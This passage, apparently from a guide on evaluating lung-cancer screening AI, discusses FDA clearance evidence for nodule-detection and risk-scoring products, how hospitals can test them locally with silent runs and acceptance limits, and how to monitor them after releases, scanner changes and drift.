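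Median Technologies had to meet a different standard for eyonis LCS, which scores cancer risk. The clearance, which Innolitics reproduces, required in advance that the software alone exceed 70% for both sensitivity and specificity. On 1,147 people, 342 of them with cancer, it reached 84.5% and 80.3%. Seventy per cent would be far too low for a program that set scans aside, but this one works alongside a radiologist. Sixteen radiologists also read 480 cases with and without the software. With it, their agreement with one another on what to do next for the patient rose from a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. This is the closest either clearance comes to testing agreement on follow-up, and it measures agreement only among radiologists.

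Some clearances mention Lung-RADS. The text for qCT LN Quant, also on Innolitics, describes a Lung-RADS calculator based on the ACR's guideline, whose results are for information only. Even if the calculator applies the guideline correctly, it can still give the wrong category when the nodule measurement is wrong. *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that qCT Lung, from the same product family, was cleared in November 2026 to detect nodules from 4 mm and describe their texture, calcification, spikes and size. Those features determine most of a Lung-RADS category, but clearance to measure them doesn't show that the resulting category matches a radiologist's, so buyers who need that evidence would need to ask for it separately.

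The FDA also clears a product as it exists at one point in time. Its letter to Fujifilm refers to guidance on when a change to the software requires a new notification, so manufacturers can make some changes without one. A hospital may therefore run a different release from the one tested in the clearance study.

### Testing at the hospital before switching on

Two recent reviews give reasons to repeat the test locally. *Artificial Intelligence in Low-Dose Computed Tomography Lung Cancer Screening* warns that programs can learn quirks of the sites that supplied their training scans and then do worse in routine screening. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* cites a test of two commercial systems on 102 routine scans with 5 mm slices. The systems found 80.2% to 89.2% of the nodules and masses, with 5.28 to 7.97 false marks per scan, while radiologists found 90.4%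 to 94.3%, with 1.61 to 3.56.

The simplest local test is a silent run. The software processes every new screening scan and stores its results in a separate database, while radiologists report as usual without seeing them. This keeps their reports free of incorporation bias without requiring second readings. Once radiologists see the results in daily use, getting such reports will require extra readings.

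Besides the nodule records needed to trace disagreements, the team should record each scan's slice thickness, reconstruction kernel and software release, and whether processing failed. Fujifilm's program, for example, needs slices under 3 mm and both lungs in view, and a silent run shows how often a hospital's scans don't meet those requirements.

A silent run raises an ethical problem because the software will sometimes mark a large nodule that the radiologist's report doesn't mention. In the Brazilian study, the software put 41 scans in category 4 that the radiologists had called negative, which would be about 53 per 1,000. A radiologist should look at such scans within a week or so and contact the patient if the nodule is real. The original report still serves as the reference, and the team records the correction beside it.

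The other disagreements can wait until the end. At the Brazilian rate, the software and the radiologist would disagree on whether about 190 of 1,000 scans are positive. Reviewing those scans at three minutes each would take nine to ten hours, plus the time for a random sample of scans on which they agree.

The team should write down its limits before the run starts, because people who have spent months installing software tend to accept poor results. The limits below are examples for a hospital that wants to set scans aside, and the last column shows how the Brazilian software compares with them.

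| What the team counts | Example limit | Brazilian result |
|---|---|---|
| Category 4 scans that the software called negative | Upper 95% limit under 5% | 1 of 52, upper limit about 9%: fails |
| Category 3 scans that the software called negative | At most 15% | 10 of 95 (11%): passes |
| Scans set aside | At least 50% | 507 of 779 (65%): passes |
| Scans that the software could not process | At most 2% | Unknown, 11 of 790 missing without a reason |

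The protocol should also say whether a missed category 4 scan still counts as a miss if later tests find nothing. Not counting the Brazilian one would leave no misses among 51 scans, but the upper limit would still be 5.7%. Meeting the 5% limit takes 59 category 4 scans, or roughly 1,000 consecutive scans, which a programme screening 80 people a week would collect in about three months.

A hospital that only wants to reorder its queue would need just two limits, a minimum share of category 4 scans moved to the front and a maximum share of all scans moved there. If these were set at 90% and 20%, the Brazilian software would pass, with 96% and 15%. Passing would not show that the software is fit for other uses.

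### Checking again after changes

Once the software is in use, a new release is the easiest change to test. The hospital keeps a fixed set of perhaps 200 scans from the silent run, including every category 4 scan, and runs each release on it before installing it. Most categories should stay the same, and someone should look at every scan whose category changed. If a new release moves six scans from category 3 to category 2, the number of scans in each category may barely change, but those six people would have waited an extra six months for their next scan.

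When a hospital changes its reconstruction settings, it needs new images to test the software. For a few weeks, the scanner can produce both the old and the new reconstructions from the same raw data, and the team can compare the software's categories for each pair. Even a change that looks trivial to a radiologist is worth testing, since a sharper kernel made Aview dismiss most of the solid nodules in the Tianjin scans as calcified. A new scanner can't be tested this way, because nobody should be scanned twice just for a test. The hospital can instead return to a silent run for the first 100 or so scans and have a radiologist read all of them.

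Between changes, the easiest warning sign to monitor is the share of scans that the software flags. If it normally flags 25% and the hospital screens 100 people a month, chance alone will move the monthly figure by four or five points either way. A drop to 10% would stand out in a single month. A rise to 35% might not, but it would be clear if it persisted over 400 scans. Charting the figure separately for each scanner helps, because the average can hide a fault on one of four machines.

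The same chart should show each radiologist's positive rate as a separate line. Some of these rates will probably rise after the software goes live, as the rate did in the Seoul trial. If one reader's rate doubles and another's stays flat, they are using the software differently, and meeting to compare the marks they accept and reject may help more than a software update.

A hospital that sets scans aside can't tell how many positive ones the software has missed unless radiologists still read some of the set-aside scans. Reading one in ten is a reasonable start. The sampled scans should enter the ordinary worklist without a label, because a radiologist who knows that the software has cleared a scan may read it less carefully. At the Brazilian rate, about one set-aside scan in 46 would be positive, so a hospital that sampled 50 a month would find roughly one a month. Distinguishing a true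 doubling of that rate from chance would take several hundred sampled scans, or most of a year.

Hospitals that run the same release with similar scanner settings can shorten that wait by pooling their records. Ten programmes that each screen 1,000 people a year would together see about 200 category 4B scans a year, compared with about 20 for a single programme. Pooling works only if the hospitals store the same fields and define a miss in the same way. A randomised trial listed in Veeva's *evaluation of ai assisted ldct screening in lung cancer* will compare readings with and without software in 1,120 people. At the Brazilian cancer rate, about 13 of them would have cancer, so even a trial of that size would provide little information about missed cancers.
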